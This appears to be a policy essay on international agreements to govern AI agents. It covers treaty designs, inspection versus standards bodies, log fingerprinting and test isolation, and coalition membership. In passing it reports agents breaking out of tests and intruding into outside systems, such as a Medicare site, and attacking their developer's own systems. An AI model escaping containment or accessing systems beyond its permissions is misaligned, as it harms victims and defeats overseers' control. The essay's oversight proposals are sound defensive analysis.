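Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested exploring a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards" in his speech to the Assembly on September 26. Countries would first agree on principles and set up institutions, then add detailed duties in protocols. He said they might also need an institution that sets technical standards, as the ITU does, and carries out verification, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear technology. Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, also called for a common legal framework. A declaration signed by legislators supports the convention too, but their signatures can't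 commit their governments to a treaty.

Balakrishnan was cautious about his own idea, telling reporters that it was too early to say whether a convention was necessary and that the lack of trust between countries was a fundamental problem, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*. As a starting point, he suggested comparable tests and fast cross-border reporting of serious incidents, both of which countries could start without a treaty.

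*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed of these designs. The convention would cover AI's risks, how to share its benefits, and who makes major decisions about it. A protocol on public safety would sort AI into four levels. Systems at the lowest level would need no international rules, and those at the next would need licenses based on common safety standards. Developers could build very high-risk systems only in a joint international laboratory, and extremely dangerous ones would be banned until adequate safeguards existed. A small group of countries could adopt the protocol first, though it would eventually have to apply to everyone.

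This design fits agents badly in one respect, because an agent's tools and permissions can change after it gets a license. A protocol for agents would need rules on permissions and containment as well as licenses for models.

A framework convention can also stall if countries sign the principles and then argue for years about the duties. This happened with the climate convention, but not with the treaty to protect the ozone layer. Countries adopted the ozone framework in 1985 and a protocol limiting harmful chemicals in 1987, and the protocol took effect in 1989. Only a few companies made the chemicals, and they were developing substitutes. There are also few leading AI developers, but there are already thousands of developers and operators of agents.

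The Council of Europe already has a framework convention on AI, which it opened for signature in September 2024 to countries inside and outside Europe. The United States and Britain were among the first to sign. The convention mainly protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It generally excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with those interests. OpenAI could therefore argue that the convention did not cover the June test that led to the Medicare intrusion. Any new convention would need to cover internal tests explicitly.

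The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes a single instrument with annexes that governments can negotiate and put into practice. Annexes would suit AI agents quite well, because a technical group could update one on test isolation without reopening the main text. But countries would have to agree in advance to let the group make such changes, and many governments dislike accepting duties they haven't seen.

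### Inspectors or a standards body

Støre has compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Stubb would prefer a similar body within the UN but wants to keep other options open, so that nobody rejects the idea just because the UN would run it. He seems to have had President Trump in mind. Støre has also suggested the G7 and the G20, which he considers more focused than the UN. Carney has proposed a separate body for "technological stability".

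The nuclear comparison is politically awkward. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections, while the five recognized nuclear powers open only the sites they choose. An AI inspectorate would need two of those five, the United States and China, to accept inspections at sites they had not chosen, because most of the sites worth inspecting are there.

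In *Foreign Affairs* on December 3, Robert Trager (2026), co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a body with no inspectors. His main model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. The G7 created FATF with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. FATF assesses whether countries' laws and regulators stop illegal transactions, and puts countries that fail on a gray list or a blacklist. Banks then charge more to do business in those countries or stop altogether. FATF has grown from 16 to 40 members, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to follow its standards.

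The AI version would work in much the same way:

1. Governments found the body through a summit or ministerial declaration.
2. Members agree on safety standards, such as outside evaluations and a ban on models that threaten critical infrastructure.
3. Each member writes the standards into its own law.
4. The body certifies countries that meet the standards and names those that don't.
5. Members restrict trade in AI products, chips and cloud services with countries that fail.

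Much of the checking would be easy. The body could read American laws and executive orders to find out whether the United States requires companies to report incidents. It could also get data from the companies that supply computing power, and directly from developers. Trager thinks governments could set up the body within months, and that the United States and China would probably join, especially if their trading partners did.

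The proposal has two advantages for agent security. The body could update its standards quickly after an incident, as FATF did within weeks of the September 11 attacks, and it could make practical measures, such as isolating dangerous tests, a condition of certification. But FATF's own assessments have found that countries are better at passing laws than at applying them, and a regulator without engineers would have the same problem applying rules for agents.

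The timetable is also optimistic. Founding the body might take months, but few countries have an AI equivalent of the bank regulators that FATF's members already had. Most countries in the World Internet Conference study lacked good arrangements for reporting AI incidents.

### What an inspector could check

Training an advanced model takes far more equipment than running a copy. Meta used more than 16,000 specialized chips to train Llama 3.1 405B, the model in the institutes' 2024 math test. Anyone can download that model and run a compressed version on one server with eight such chips. The compressed file is about 400 gigabytes, so a connection of 10 gigabits per second could carry it to another country in under six minutes. An agent also needs a harness and some credentials, which take up very little space.

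Large training sites are reasonable targets for inspection because they use a great deal of electricity and their chips come from a handful of suppliers. Continuations, a personal blog, argues that inspectors could account for chips much as the IAEA accounts for nuclear material, and visit data centers at short notice. These measures might show how much computing power a company had and roughly how it was using that power, but they would reveal little about what an agent did after somebody copied it to a rented server.

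| Promise | What an inspector could do | What the inspector could miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large training runs happen only at declared sites | Check chip deliveries, electricity use and equipment | A run spread over many small sites, or chips bought through shell companies |
| Tests of hacking ability have no internet access | Try to get out of the test environment and examine its network | Tests at undeclared sites |
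| Developers keep agents' logs unaltered | Compare the logs with digital fingerprints taken earlier | Actions that the system never recorded |
| Developers report intrusions | Search a sample of logs and compare it with victims' reports | Intrusions that neither the logs nor the victims show |
| Nobody uses a downloadable model for attacks | Very little | Almost everything |

A digital fingerprint, or hash, is a short code calculated from a file. If anyone changes the file, the code no longer matches. A developer could send the fingerprint of each day's logs to an independent body without revealing what the logs contain. After a break-in like the one at the Medicare site, an inspector could recalculate the fingerprints to check that nobody had edited the records of the test. The system would have to create the fingerprints somewhere the agents couldn't reach.

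None of this proves that a developer declared every test. Nuclear inspectors have had the same problem. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had a secret weapons program, some of it at a site they had been visiting regularly. The IAEA later asked countries for wider powers, including access to undeclared places. A secret test of an agent would be much easier to hide than a uranium plant, because it could run on ordinary rented servers.

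Cloud companies could supply some of the missing evidence, as Trager suggests. They know which customer rents a server and how many chips that customer uses. If the Japanese hotel group gave a cloud company the IP address and time of an intrusion, the cloud company could usually identify the customer. Without that information, it would struggle to tell an agent booking hotels from one breaking into hotel systems. Reading every customer's traffic would seriously invade their privacy, and encryption would hide much of it anyway.

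The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* considers nuclear arms control the right model for governing AI, but points out that an unverifiable freeze on development would depend on trust. The United States would not want to stop while China might be continuing in secret. This objection is strong against a freeze but weaker against security measures. A country could gain a lead over its rivals by secretly ignoring a freeze, whereas a company that secretly skipped test isolation would save some time and money, but its agents might attack its own systems, as OpenAI's did.

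Military and intelligence agencies may want agents that can break into foreign networks, and they won't let foreign inspectors watch their tests. An inspection agreement would almost certainly have to exclude these agencies, which would leave out some of the most dangerous agents. Inspecting commercial developers' containment and logs would still be worthwhile, and national regulators or accredited auditors could do it before any international agency existed.

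### Should a few countries start, or everyone?

Recent experience supports starting with willing countries. Twenty countries had signed the Call for Control about two months after the Hugging Face break-in, whereas the UN cybercrime convention still isn't in force seven years after the vote to draft it. AI changes too quickly for that timetable. The NUS Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* argues that middle powers must build new institutions led by people with deep knowledge of AI. Balakrishnan proposes a UN convention but also wants flexible coalitions that can move ahead and let others join later.

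One argument for universal membership is that agents can run in countries outside an agreement. If ten countries required cloud companies to keep records, a criminal could rent a server in an eleventh. Another argument is fairness, since countries are less likely to accept rules that others wrote for them. India, for example, has stayed out of the Budapest Convention on cybercrime partly because it had no role in drafting it. Dissatisfied governments may also support a second treaty, as they did with cybercrime, where investigators now have two overlapping texts.

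Supporters of small groups can answer that FATF also began with rules written by a few rich countries, and most of the world eventually adopted them. Countries outside the group can reply that many had little choice, because they would otherwise have lost access to banks. Blacklisting a poor country for lacking AI regulators could cut it off from useful technology without making anyone safer.

Another option is to use existing forums and laws. The Future Society's *2025 Athens Roundtable Report* identifies significant value in strengthening existing forums rather than relying mainly on new institutions. Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin group AlgorithmWatch, goes further. He says in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years, while Europe and the United States could hold developers liable now under existing laws, including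 those against hacking. Enforcing these laws would help less with intrusions an agent makes unprompted, where intent is hard to prove, and would not give Australia a contact point in Washington.

How many countries need to join at the start probably depends on what the agreement is for. Incident notification and recognition of test results can both start with a few countries. A list of trusted issuers of agent identities needs broad membership from early on, or it will exclude honest businesses in poorer countries. Small groups could be fairer to outsiders by publishing drafts, inviting them to comment and promising to admit any country that meets the conditions.

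### Would it work without the United States and China?

Many analysts doubt that a global standards body could achieve much without the American and Chinese governments, according to Reporter.gr. The countries pushing hardest for controls mostly buy AI from American and Chinese companies. If an American developer's agent breaks into an Australian server, only American authorities can readily search the developer's offices or order it to stop a test. The American government has shown little interest in an international body. Trump told the UN in September that the United States would reject any globalist plan to control AI, and Kratsios made a similar point there.

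The best reply is that other governments can deal with the companies directly. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) describes the leading laboratories as powerful actors that can alter global security faster than states can design regulations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN that the most important decisions about AI should not be up to laboratories in San Francisco alone. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Paris Call. Governments can also require companies to give prompt warnings as a condition of selling AI in their markets.

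This works less well with companies that don't depend on those markets, or that publish models for anyone to download. The US government can also override a company's promises. The June order against Anthropic would have overridden a voluntary commitment to give foreign evaluators access.

Trager proposes using trade to enforce the standards. The Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on chips. South Korea makes memory, and Japan and Taiwan supply other essential materials. These countries could refuse to supply any country that fails to meet the standards. This could work against a small country, but it is hard to imagine it working against the United States, because the Dutch machines contain a light source made in San Diego and all four governments depend on American military support. FATF had the United States and the dollar behind it from the beginning,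 whereas a group of countries that buy AI would be trying to pressure the United States without that backing.

Other governments could still set up contact points, warn one another when they find an intrusion, keep logs on servers in their own countries and give their hospitals the same defensive advice. They could not reliably get a developer's test records or stop a test in California. An agreement without the two powers would therefore help countries respond to incidents more than it would help prevent them.

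The United States might still take part. Bessent attended Macron's meeting, the country has agreed to an incident channel with China, and Pax Silica shows that it will join coalitions that serve its own aims. It would be more likely to accept a narrow promise to pass on urgent warnings than an agency with powers over American companies. China might accept the same promise, since its power and water systems are as exposed to an escaped agent as America's.

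### The effect on small developers and security research

Binding rules usually cost small companies more in proportion to their size. If every agent needed a license, some useful projects would disappear, and large companies would face less competition. The Call for Control proposes mandatory testing with no exemption for small companies, although it covers only frontier models.

Laws can exempt most small developers by setting a size threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>, and its strictest duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. An agreement could use similar limits. Critics can object that a size threshold misses free assistants like the one in the gym case. Someone with a downloaded model and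 eight chips could do considerably more damage.

Attaching different duties to different activities would be better. Anyone who tests an agent's hacking ability with its safeguards off would have to isolate the test, because the danger doesn't depend on the company's size. Anyone who learned that their agent had entered another system would have to tell its owner, which may take only an email. Only the largest developers would need regular log reviews, outside audits and annual reports. Governments could offer a free, ready-made test environment so that small laboratories wouldn't have to build their own.

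Security researchers worry that a ban on models that "threaten critical infrastructure" could cover the tools defenders need, because a model that can find a flaw in a power company's software can also help an attacker exploit it. They also worry that a long approval process would slow down researchers while criminals carried on.

Supporters of binding rules can reply that researchers already work under similar limits, since a tester normally needs the owner's permission to attack a system. An agreement could protect anyone who tests their own systems, or someone else's with permission, as long as they contain the agent and report any escape. Independent researchers who probe systems without permission would still be at legal risk, as they are now in many countries. Governments could also protect those who act in good faith, take only the data needed to show the flaw and report it promptly.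 But this protection should not cover releasing an agent on the internet to see what it finds, because the researcher can't ask owners for permission before the agent has chosen which systems to attack.
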